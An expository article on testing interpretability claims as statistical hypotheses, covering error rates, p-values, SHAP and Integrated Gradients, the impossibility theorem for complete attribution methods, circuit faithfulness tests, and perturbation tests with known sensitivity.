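# Testing interpretability claims as statistical hypotheses with measurable error rates

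## What does it mean to test an explanation?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. A neural network computes with millions or billions of numerical parameters set by automatic training, and nobody can tell why it produced an output just by reading them. Researchers have therefore built methods that summarize the computation in a form people can inspect, such as a heat map over an X-ray or a diagram of the few components that seem to complete a sentence. People then treat the map or diagram as evidence about the model. Researchers can use statistical hypothesis testing to check how good that evidence is. They state the interpretation as a claim that could be false, set a rule in advance for deciding whether the claim holds, and work out the rule's error rates, meaning how often it gives the wrong answer.

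Testing explanations as statistical hypotheses is fairly recent in interpretability research. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) treated the search for important inputs as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once, because false discoveries could mislead scientists or doctors who act on them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used the same framework to prove limits on a popular family of methods. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the internal parts of language models. Two claims recur in this work: "the model uses this input feature" and "this circuit produces this behaviour". The first concerns only the model's inputs and outputs, while the second concerns the computation that connects them.

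### What the methods produce

An input feature is one coordinate of a model's input, such as a pixel in an image or the income column in a table of loan applicants. An attribution method gives each input feature an attribution score, a number meant to express how much that input feature contributed to one output. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the input feature changes slightly. Two more elaborate methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the output with the model's output on a baseline, such as an all-black image or the training data, and divide the difference among the input features. Users often take a score near zero to mean that the model ignores the input feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero SHAP values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the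 trial's measure of patient survival.

A network turns an input into an output by computing intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on those activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this gap as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Its internal units are called latents, and researchers often name a latent after what the inputs that activate it have in common.

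Shi and colleagues describe a language model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) and feed-forward layers, and its edges carry the output of one node to the input of another. A circuit is a subgraph that supposedly carries out a given behaviour. One of their examples is the "greater-than" task. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", a competent model should continue with a number above 73. The score compares the probability the model gives to later years with the probability it gives to earlier ones.

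To run a circuit alone, the researcher has to replace the values on the edges left out. Ablation replaces them with zero or an average. Activation patching replaces each one with the value the same edge carried on another input, such as the same sentence with 1901 instead of 1973, which keeps the grammar and removes the constraint. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run this way, reproduces the full model's behaviour over a set of prompts.

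Patching also works in the opposite direction, to measure the effect of a single component. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes running the model on the altered prompt, copying in selected activations from the original prompt, and computing the share of the original behaviour that returns:

recovery = (patched score − altered score) / (original score − altered score)

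If the score is 4 on the original prompt, 0 on the altered one and 3 after patching, the component has recovered 75% of the behaviour.

### Errors and their names

A test starts with a null hypothesis, the default claim that the evidence may lead us to reject. For the first of the two recurring claims, a natural null is "the output does not depend on this input feature", and the alternative hypothesis is that it does, by at least some stated amount. Rejecting a true null is a false positive, or type I error, and failing to reject a false null is a false negative, or type II error. Specificity is the probability of not rejecting a true null, and sensitivity, also called power, is the probability of rejecting a false one.

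A table of counts makes the definitions concrete. In the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, an input feature counted as used if varying it moved the output more than varying 80% of the others did, so roughly one in five qualified. Take 1,000 input features at that rate, and an invented detector that flags some of them:

| | Model uses it | Model does not use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 160 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 240 |
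| Detector does not flag it | 40 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The detector's sensitivity is 160/200, or 80%, and its specificity is 720/800, or 90%, so its false-positive rate is 10%. Yet 80 of its 240 flags, a third, are wrong. That proportion depends on how many of the input features the model uses. If it used only 20 of the 1,000, a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 16 correct flags and 98 wrong ones, so 86% of its flags would be wrong. A low false-positive rate alone does not make a typical finding trustworthy, and the problem grows with the number of tests.

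Filling in such a table requires the true answer for every row. For input features, Bilodeau and colleagues found it by making 20 copies of an example, changing one input feature by a different amount in each, and recording how the output changed. For circuits, the true answer usually can't be obtained, so Shi and colleagues included two circuits that programmers had written directly into a model's weights.

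Most tests compute a p-value and use it to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were correct. The significance level is a cut-off, often 0.05, that the researcher chooses before seeing the data. If the other assumptions hold, rejecting the null hypothesis only when the p-value is at or below the significance level keeps the false-positive rate at or below that level.

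Suppose a researcher wants to show that a proposed circuit is unusually faithful. The null hypothesis is that it is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. The researcher draws 29 random circuits, and the proposed circuit beats all of them. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of this is at most 0.9^29 ≈ 0.047, so the test rejects the null at the 0.05 level. With 28 random circuits, the bound would be 0.052 and the test would not reject.

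The calculation that gives 0.047 assumes the null is true, so 0.047 is not the probability that the null is true. A p-value above 0.05 does not establish the null either, because a test with little power will usually miss a real effect. A small p-value does not identify which assumption failed. If the researcher tried fifty candidate circuits and presented the best, the p-value may be small for that reason alone. Greenland and colleagues warn that statistical significance also differs from importance, since with enough data a trivial effect becomes significant. This matters especially for language models, because running another thousand prompts may cost almost nothing.

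A confidence interval helps here because it gives a range of effect sizes compatible with the data instead of a single verdict. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated valid uses. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, though many still overstate how certain an interval is. If trained readers misinterpret such well-studied quantities, they are unlikely to interpret attribution scores more accurately. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) explicitly compares explanations to statistics. It treats them as statistics of functions, numbers that summarise a model much as an average summarises a dataset, and argues that many of them have no clear interpretation.

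### Where chance enters

All these definitions involve probability, but a trained network is a fixed function and seems to contain none. As Asiaee notes, the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output.

Statisticians have faced a version of this puzzle. In *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) consider a researcher with data on all 50 US states. The researcher can calculate the exact difference in average earnings between two groups of states, so its standard error should be zero, yet researchers routinely report a positive one. Abadie and colleagues explain that a positive standard error can be legitimate because the units may be a sample from a larger population, or because the question may concern something unobserved, such as what average earnings in a state with a high minimum wage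 would have been without it.

The second gap is much smaller for a network, because a researcher can run the same input with and without the intervention, which an economist cannot do with a state. *Interpretability As A Science* adds that the whole "world" under study is explicitly defined, so one could in principle compute the answer over all possible inputs. In practice, there are far too many inputs and interventions to run, and many claims are meant to apply beyond the network being studied. Researchers have therefore treated different things as random, or nothing at all, and "error rate" means something different in each case.

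Bilodeau and colleagues do without it. Their null hypothesis is a set of models, for instance all those whose output stays constant when a given input feature changes nearby, and the alternative is another set, say those whose output changes by at least a fixed amount. A decision rule takes the attribution scores and returns a probability of rejection, which is 0 or 1 unless the user chooses to toss a coin. Specificity is then the lowest probability of not rejecting across every model in the null set, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting across every model in the alternative set. (Their paper attaches the names "type I" and "type II" the other way round from standard usage, but specificity and sensitivity have their ordinary meanings.)

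The resulting error rate is a worst-case guarantee, not a frequency. Someone who ignores the model and rejects with probability 0.3 has specificity 0.7 and sensitivity 0.3, and the two add up to one whatever the rejection probability. The impossibility theorem shows that a large class of attribution methods cannot guarantee a higher total than this kind of guessing. The worst model in a set may be one that no training run would ever produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues added experiments on networks trained in the ordinary way.

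A more familiar choice is to sample inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that the effect of patching one component is exact for a single prompt and its altered counterpart, but varies a great deal from prompt to prompt. A circuit-finding method therefore uses a finite set of prompts to estimate the average effect over all prompts of a certain kind. The error rate here is how often new sets of prompts, of the same size and from the same source, would lead to a wrong conclusion about this one network. The source of the prompts is part of the claim, so a test on sentences about wars that began in 1973 gives no error rate for sentences about prices.

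Interventions can also be the random element. In one of Asiaee's examples, the researcher swaps each of several internal variables, with some probability, for its value on another input. With a probability of 0.1 the claim is about mild disturbances, and with 0.5 it is a different claim about severe ones, even if the network and prompts are the same. In the example of the 29 random circuits, the prompts could stay fixed and only the draw of circuits would be random. The false-positive rate is the probability, over such draws, of calling a circuit exceptional when it is not exceptional within its comparison class. *Interpretability As A Science* illustrates how much the answer depends on that class by noting that apples may have a lot of vitamin C compared with other foods but not compared with other fruits. Shi and colleagues deliberately vary the class of random circuits to make their tests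 easier or harder.

Another source of chance is the network's initial weights. Training normally starts from random numbers, so a researcher can keep the architecture, draw new random weights, skip the training and apply the interpretability method to the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a test. If k out of B random networks yield an explanation that scores at least as well as the one from the trained network, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). If none of 20 random networks does, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A false positive here is a finding that the method would have produced just as readily without any training. Rejecting the null shows that the trained network differs from untrained ones on the chosen score, but not that the explanation is right. Testing against the two kinds of chance can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.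 In the paper's test on BERT, a language model from Google, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random networks at any layer.

Finally, researchers can retrain the model from scratch with new random seeds. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) did this 25 times for BERT, changing the initial weights and the order of the training data. They distinguish claims about one artefact, such as a downloaded set of weights, from claims about the procedure that produced it. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test examples with replacement and recomputes the average result each time, so the spread reflects both kinds of variation. The error rate then applies to the training procedure, not just to one trained model.

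It also takes more computation to obtain than the other error rates. Each of the 25 runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Few circuit studies attempt anything like it. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) notes that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI, typically do not know whether it exists under a different seed. The evidence so far on whether findings hold across seeds is mixed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that attention heads that look back one position appeared at roughly the same stage of training in every seed of Pythia-14M, a very small language model. But a 2025 study by Rivière and Trott, cited in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, found that the layers containing the heads most responsible for telling word senses apart varied from seed to seed.

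### Making a vague claim testable

No observation would count against the claim "this input feature matters", so it is not yet a hypothesis. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. For some models, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the training images of prepubescent children, so a model can learn to look for the tag instead of the bones. The tag covers many pixels, so a hypothesis about whether a model uses it concerns a group of input features, not a single one.

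Their measure of reliance specifies most of what the vague sentence leaves open. The behaviour is the model's assignment of an image to the pre-puberty class. The inputs are untagged X-rays that the model assigns to another class. The effect size is the proportion of those X-rays that move into the pre-puberty class when someone pastes the tag on. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "normal" if this proportion was below 0.1 for every class and every artificial signal they tried, and "spurious" if it was above 0.85 for any of them. For the tag alone, the null hypothesis can be that the proportion is at most 0.1, and the alternative that it is at least 0.85. A model whose proportion falls between these values fits neither hypothesis, so the test has no guaranteed error rate for it.

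With the claim in this form, we can calculate the error rates. We draw five suitable X-rays at random, paste the tag on each, and reject the null if at least three change class. For a model at the 0.1 limit, we reject the null 0.9% of the time, so the specificity is at least 99.1%. For a model at 0.85, we reject it 97.3% of the time, which is the sensitivity. The only randomness is in which X-rays we draw, and the conclusion applies only to this model and the population the X-rays came from.

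The test's error rates depend heavily on the stated size of the effect. If a reliance of 0.2 were already concerning, the same rule would detect it only 6% of the time, and distinguishing 0.2 from 0.1 with tolerable error rates would take at least several dozen X-rays. The test also requires someone to have thought of the tag. In a study of 200 participants by Adebayo and colleagues, those who did not know what to look for could not detect a model's reliance on such a signal with any of the explanation methods tested. Attribution scores cover every pixel at once, so no one has to guess in advance, but in the same experiments they sometimes highlighted the artificial signal in models that did not rely on it.

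## Can attribution scores show whether a model uses an input feature?

The false alarms in the X-ray experiments could have come from a badly chosen method or a careless reading of the heat maps. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular attribution methods, have a more basic problem. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that when these scores are used to judge how a model responds to modest changes in an input feature, no rule for reading them can guarantee better error rates than guessing, unless the user already knows that the model is fairly simple. They posted the proof as a preprint in December 2022 and published it in *PNAS* in January 2024. The proof does not cover every attribution method or every question about a model, and researchers have since found conditions under which the scores support firm conclusions.

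### Testing with the scores alone

Suppose a user wants to explain a model f's output at one input x relative to a baseline, which may be a single reference input or a distribution over inputs. We write Φ(f) for the full list of attribution scores.

The null set H0 might contain every model whose output rises when the input feature increases slightly, and the alternative set H1 every model whose output falls. The decision rule, or test, is a function h that gives the probability of rejecting the null. Besides the scores it may use x and the baseline, but it may not run the model on further inputs. In this notation, the worst-case error rates are:

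specificity = lowest value of 1 − h(Φ(f)) over all f in H0

sensitivity = lowest value of h(Φ(f)) over all f in H1

People apply such tests whenever they read attribution scores by a rule, as when an auditor flags every input feature with a score above 0.05 or a doctor looks only at the tallest bars in a chart. Because h can be any function of the scores, a limit on h applies to every possible rule of this kind. A longer computation or a larger sample would not remove the limit, because the scores in Φ(f) are already exact.

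### Completeness and linearity

The theorem concerns methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at x and its average output over the baseline:

φ1 + … + φd = f(x) − (average of f over the baseline)

A method is linear if its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for the separate models. The proof needs only a simple case. Suppose f(x) = g1(x1) + … + gd(xd), so that each input feature contributes through its own function and none of them interact. The score for input feature j is then the score that the method would give to gj alone. Completeness fixes its value:

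φj = gj(xj) − (average of gj over the baseline)

SHAP has both properties. Its formula comes from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts with every input feature at its baseline value, switches them one at a time to their values in x, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in output from switching it, taken over all orders of switching. In the example f = x1 + x1·x2, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). If x1 switches first, it adds 1 and x2 then adds another 1. If x2 switches first, it adds nothing and x1 then adds 2. The SHAP values are therefore 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2.

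In any order, the steps lead from the baseline output to f(x), so the changes add up to the difference between the two. Their averages add up to the same difference, which makes SHAP complete. In a model without interactions, switching input feature j changes the output by the same amount wherever it comes in the order, which gives the formula for φj above.

Integrated Gradients uses a baseline point x′ and the straight line from x′ to x:

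φj = (xj − x′j) × (average of the gradient ∂f/∂xj along the line)

The sum of these over all input features is the total change in f along the line, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the method is complete. If the features don't interact, ∂f/∂xj is the slope of gj, so φj equals gj(xj) − gj(x′j).

The argument for SHAP depends on how one fills in the features that have not yet switched. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) distinguishes two main versions. Interventional SHAP, the more common one, draws the missing values without regard to the values already set. Observational SHAP draws them from their conditional distribution given the values already set. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof covers the interventional version.

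Observational SHAP scores cannot establish that a model uses an input feature either. If two columns of a table both record income and the model reads only the first, each column's value can be predicted from the other's. Observational SHAP therefore gives half the credit to the column that the model ignores.

The usual argument for SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's (2017) theorem that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy three axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this uniqueness holds only once someone has chosen how to fill in the missing values, and that the choice matters. One of the three axioms, local accuracy, is completeness, so the impossibility theorem applies to SHAP.

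### Opposite slopes with the same score

Two models, f0 and f1, each take a single input feature t. The input to explain is t = 0, and the baseline is the single point t = 1. When t is within 0.1 of zero, f0(t) = t and f1(t) = −t, so a small increase in t from 0 raises the output of f0 and lowers the output of f1.

We can bend both lines beyond t = 0.1 so that each reaches −2 at t = 1. f0 then falls from 0.1 with a slope of about −2.33, and f1 falls from −0.1 with a slope of about −2.11. Both models output 0 at the input and −2 at the baseline, so SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other complete method give each a score of 0 − (−2) = 2. Two more models, built the same way, show that we cannot tell from the score whether the model responds to t at all.

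| Model | Output for t within 0.1 of zero | Output at t = 1 | Score at t = 0 | Effect of a small increase in t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f0 | t | −2 | 2 | Raises the output |
| f1 | −t | −2 | 2 | Lowers the output |
| f2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | None |
| f3 | t | 0 | 0 | Raises the output |

f2 has a large score but does not respond to small changes in t. A user would also be wrong to conclude from a score of zero that a model ignores t, as the cancer researchers did with their eligibility criteria, because f3 uses t and scores zero. Knowing the model's prediction as well would not help, because all four models output 0 at t = 0.

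The error rates follow in two steps. Let f0 belong to the null set and f1 to the alternative set, and suppose a test rejects the null with probability p when the score is 2. Its specificity is at most 1 − p, because of f0, and its sensitivity is at most p, because of f1. Theorem 3.3 of Bilodeau and colleagues extends this to every complete and linear method and every test:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

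A user who requires 95% specificity can therefore be guaranteed at most 5% sensitivity, which is no better than rejecting at random one time in twenty.

The general proof follows the example. It starts with one model from each set, both depending only on the input feature in question. Each model is unchanged near x but altered further away, so that the averages over the baseline shift until both models give the feature the same score. All the other input features score zero in both models, so the two lists of scores are identical and any test based on them must treat the two models alike.

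This is possible under two assumptions. The first is that the class of models the user considers is rich enough to combine almost any behaviour near x with different behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, since a handful of units can produce the bends in f0 and f1. Straight lines don't meet it, because for f(t) = wt + b the score in the example would be −w, and the user could determine the slope exactly.

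The other assumption is that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the hypotheses describe. If the baseline were the point 0.1 instead of 1, f0 would score −0.1 and f1 would score 0.1, and a test could separate them perfectly. The method would then amount to querying the model at a nearby input, which is close to the alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. If most of the baseline lies nearby, the theorem still applies, but more weakly. With 99% of the baseline within 0.1 of zero, the average outputs of f0 and f1 over that part can differ by up to 0.2. To cancel this, their average outputs over the remaining 1% would have to differ by about 20, which is impossible for models with outputs between 0 and 1. Common baselines, such as an all-black image, are usually far from the input, so the assumption rarely fails.

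### Recourse, spurious features and plain gradients

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. In algorithmic recourse, someone who has received an unfavorable decision, such as a loan refusal, wants to know whether raising or lowering an input feature would improve the outcome. The two hypotheses are that a small increase helps and that it hurts. This is the contrast between f0 and f1, so the bound applies.

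The other task is finding spurious features, which are input features that correlate with the right answer in the training data for incidental reasons, like the hospital tag on the X-rays. An auditor wants to know whether the model ignores them. The paper's formal definition is a little odd because it is based on whether the output is zero rather than whether it stays unchanged. The conclusion also holds for the more natural definition, because f0's output changes with t near zero and f2's does not, yet both score 2.

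The plain gradient, which is not a complete method, easily separates these cases. At t = 0 it is 1 for f0, −1 for f1 and 0 for f2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that its sign gives the right direction for recourse if the change is small enough, but how small depends on the model. A model's output could rise until t = 0.01 and then fall well below its starting value by t = 0.1. An applicant who raised t by 0.1 would then be worse off, even though the gradient at zero was positive. If the user fixes the size of the change in advance and allows a rich class of models, the gradient offers no guarantee either.

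A limit on how quickly the model's slope can change makes it possible to guarantee that small enough increases raise the output. Suppose the slope at x is s, with s positive, and the slope can change by at most β per unit of t. Then any increase in t smaller than 2s/β raises the output. With s = 1 and β = 5, this covers increases below 0.4, but with β = 200 it covers only those below 0.01. The gradient is the same in both cases, so the user also needs β to know which increases are guaranteed to raise the output.

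Proposition 3.10 in Bilodeau and colleagues' paper concerns averages instead of worst cases, so it partly answers the objection that models like f0 and f1 are rare. They prove that, in a simple family of models, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for the local effect at least a quarter of the time. (Their proof assumes a baseline with a mean of zero, but the proposition doesn't state this.) The sign can be wrong even for a linear model. If f(t) = wt, the score is w times the difference between t and the baseline mean, so its sign is the opposite of the slope's whenever t is below that mean. A user could correct for this in a linear model by reversing the sign when t is below the mean. The same correction gives the wrong answer for f0, where the input is below the baseline and the score is positive. It would suggest a negative slope, but the true slope near zero is positive.

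### Results on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They computed attribution scores for 20 examples and compared them with the effects they had measured directly.

They presented the results as ROC curves, a standard way to judge a detector without choosing a single cut-off. For each possible cut-off, the researcher flags every input feature whose score exceeds it, then calculates the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate. A perfect detector reaches a sensitivity of 1 with no false positives, while random flagging produces the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, so the diagonal is also the limit in Theorem 3.3.

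SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on almost every dataset. On the tabular datasets, three other methods sometimes did better: plain gradients; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input; and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. On the image datasets, every method was close to chance.

These error rates are averages over networks that nobody designed to fool the methods, which largely addresses the concern that the theorem applies only to unusual cases. In the image experiments, gradients and LIME also fail, which the theorem does not predict. But the experiments test for only one kind of use, in which the model responds comparatively strongly when an input feature varies around its current value. A method that measures something else could do no better than chance in this comparison and still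 measure its own quantity correctly.

### What a SHAP value does measure

The main defence of SHAP is that its values divide up the difference between one prediction and the average prediction over the baseline. The score of 2 for f0 is correct in this sense, since changing t from 1 to 0 raises the output by 2. A bank could use such a score to explain why one applicant's predicted risk is higher than a reference applicant's.

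Users often want more than this. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses interventional SHAP values to explain predictions of complications during surgery. It correctly describes the scores as adding up to the difference between the prediction and the average baseline output. But it also interprets a positive score to mean that the feature "generally increases the output of the model". In the model f1, t has a positive score, but the output falls when t increases slightly. If a surgical team could adjust t, that interpretation could lead them to adjust it in the wrong direction.

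*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* holds researchers responsible, since they seldom discuss how a method's numbers relate to the questions people have. On this view, the mistake is using SHAP to answer a question about something it doesn't measure. This defence of SHAP is sound, but anyone who accepts it can no longer use a SHAP value as evidence of what the model would do if the input feature changed slightly, which is what recourse requires.

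Scores can also mislead people who use them to learn about the world rather than the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model by cancelling noise in another variable. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise and a second sensor records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and plain gradients can all give the second sensor a non-zero score, even though its reading alone carries no information about the signal. The model does use the second sensor, but a scientist would be wrong to take the score as evidence that the sensor's reading is associated with the signal.

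### Other properties that cannot go together

Several other proofs show that attribution methods cannot have every property people would like. The conflicts between properties are related, but only Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequences as error rates.

The earliest of these proofs, in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019), already involved completeness. It covers models made of linear pieces, which include many neural networks. Within one piece, the model responds to each input feature in a constant way, so an explanation should arguably stay the same there too. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no method with one score per input feature can, for every such model, keep its scores the same within each piece and also be complete. This is because a linear function of d input features has d weights and a constant term, and d scores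 cannot hold all d + 1 numbers.

Srinivas and Fleuret's example for Integrated Gradients uses a model equal to x1 + 3x2 when both input features are at most 1, and to 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With the baseline at (0, 0), x1 and x2 score 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), so x1 looks more important. At (1.5, 1.5) they score 2.5 and 3.5, so x2 looks more important, even though the model is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2 at both points. The scores differ in this way because they combine the model's sensitivities along the whole line from the baseline, which passes through both pieces of the model. To fix this, Srinivas and Fleuret also give scores to the network's biases (its internal constants).

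*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) shows that for some models no attribution method can meet two requirements at once, a result that does not depend on completeness. The attributions must point in a direction that gets the user a better decision whenever one is within reach, and they must change smoothly, so that similar people receive similar advice. Suppose a person at position x succeeds if x² is at least 1, and can move at most one unit. Someone at 0.5 must move right and someone at −0.5 must move left, so a smoothly varying score must be zero somewhere between them. A person at that point could also succeed by moving, but a score of zero gives them no direction. One way to avoid the conflict is to let the method return several attributions for the same person.

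Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all fit a simple model to the complex one, each over its own set of nearby or altered inputs. Plain gradients use a vanishingly small region around the input, while Integrated Gradients use the line between the input and the baseline. They proved that an explanation that fits well over one set of inputs will fit badly over some other set, unless the complex model was already simple. The error on that other set is at least the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve. There is therefore no best explanation without specifying which inputs it should cover. This helps explain why SHAP and gradients gave such different ROC curves on some tables, where the researchers had measured local effects.

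*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when input features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information, no ranking of features can be faithful to each trained model, stable under retraining and complete. Here, "complete" means that the ranking orders all the input features, which is unrelated to the adding-up property of SHAP. A model may learn to rely on either of two collinear features, so a faithful ranking can change from one training run to the next. In 68% of 77 public datasets, the most important feature according to SHAP changed with retraining. The paper does not attribute this to an error in SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. The instability matters for anyone who treats a score from one trained model as a finding about the data.

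### When the scores do support a conclusion

Scientists commonly average the absolute SHAP values of each input feature over a dataset and discard the features with small averages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that this can discard a feature the model uses, even though the averages draw on much more information than the scores for one input. They constructed a model on data that lie on a ring in two dimensions. The first feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring, although the model's output clearly depends on it. Interventional SHAP combines the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another, and many of these combinations fall off the ring. They chose the model's outputs there to cancel the first feature's scores on the ring.

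Their solution is to compute SHAP values for those combinations as well. They define the extended distribution, which draws each input feature independently from the values it takes in the data. A feature's SHAP value is zero at every point that this distribution can produce if and only if the model ignores the feature on all those points. This is consistent with the four-model example, where the score of f3 is zero at t = 0 but would not be zero at every other value of t, because the output of f3 varies.

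A version for small but non-zero averages gives a test. Suppose the model's output lies between 0 and 1, there are d input features, and one feature's average absolute SHAP value over the extended distribution is at most ε. Then some model that ignores that feature has a mean squared difference from the original of less than d²ε. With ten input features and ε = 0.0001, this bound is 0.01, which means a typical difference below 0.1. The null hypothesis is that every model that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference from the original of at least 0.01, and the alternative is that the original model ignores the feature. The test rejects the null when the average is at most 0.0001. If the SHAP values are exact, its specificity and sensitivity are both 100%. Theorem 3.3 does not rule this out, because the test uses scores from the whole distribution to answer a question about the whole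 distribution.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input features grows. With 100 features, ε would have to be one in a million to give the same bound. The differences are also averages over the extended distribution, which may contain combinations that never occur, such as a ten-year-old with a mortgage. The difference on real cases could therefore be larger. Researchers can approximate the extended distribution by shuffling each column of their data table separately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, for KernelSHAP, the usual way of approximating SHAP values. They also say that better methods exist for people who only want to remove input features.

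In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues asked more broadly when an explanation is informative. A user starts with a class of possible models and rules out some of them by learning the model's prediction at one input. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the remaining models could behave on a random sample of other inputs. This standard is easy to meet, because the explanation only has to rule out a small amount of behaviour with some positive probability.

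Even so, SHAP does not meet that standard for decision trees of unlimited depth. Its values at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share a coordinate with that input. A deep enough tree can match those values and still produce any predictions on a finite random sample, because the sample will almost surely contain no points that share a coordinate with the input. If the user knows a maximum depth for the tree, SHAP becomes informative.

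Gradients behave similarly. The function t − 0.001·sin(2000t) is never more than 0.001 away from the straight line t, but its gradient at zero is −1. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but become informative when the user has a limit on both the slope and how fast it changes. The bound β in the recourse example limited how fast the slope changes.

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. They are compatible with the guarantee for averaged SHAP values because the two results use different standards. Günther and colleagues ask which models the user can exclude with certainty, and a complicated enough model can always behave unexpectedly between the points the user has checked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' exact results use the whole distribution, and their result for samples includes an error term. Günther and colleagues leave for future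 work what a user could exclude with high probability.

Some explanations are informative even for very complicated models because they describe how the model behaves across a whole region of inputs. For example, if we know the nearest input that would receive a different decision, we also know that every closer input receives the same decision as the original. The programs that search for such inputs usually cannot prove that they have found the nearest one, and without that proof, some closer inputs might also receive a different decision.

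Günther and colleagues recommend that explanations come with information about the model's complexity or stability, which a SHAP chart normally lacks. They also say that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where a wrong lead does little harm. A user who has only the scores has no guarantee that the model uses a particular input feature, however large or small the scores are.

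## How can querying the model directly give known error rates?

The impossibility theorem applies to a user who has only the attribution scores. A user who can also run the model on inputs they choose can do much better. In the four-model example, when t is raised from 0 to 0.05, the output of f0 rises, that of f1 falls, and that of f2 stays the same, which is enough to tell f0 from the other two. Bilodeau and colleagues built a test on this idea and calculated how many runs of the model it needs. Other researchers draw the new inputs from a statistical model of the data, which changes both the guarantee and the question.

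### Perturbing an input feature at random

Let c(t) be the size of the change in the output when we raise an input feature by t and keep the others fixed. The null hypothesis is that c(t) = 0 for every t up to a limit δ. The alternative is that c(t) is at least ε for some t in that range. We draw n values of t uniformly at random between 0 and δ, run the model at each, and reject the null if the output changes for any of them.

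This rule follows the appendix of Bilodeau and colleagues' paper, which states it for outputs above zero. The informal version in their main text rejects only if an output exceeds ε. That version must be wrong, because it would never detect a model whose largest output is exactly ε, and the alternative includes such models.

The specificity is 1, since under the null no value of t changes the output. To work out the sensitivity, we have to assume that the model is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input. Suppose c reaches ε at some point. On either side of that point c can fall by at most L per unit, so it stays above zero for a distance of at least ε/L each way. A random t lands in this window, which is 2ε/L wide, with probability 2ε/(Lδ). The test misses the effect only if all n draws miss the window, which gives the formula in Theorem 5.1:

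sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

If L = 1 and we want to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the input feature rises by up to 0.05, the window is 0.02 wide. Each draw falls in it with probability 0.4, so five draws give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%.

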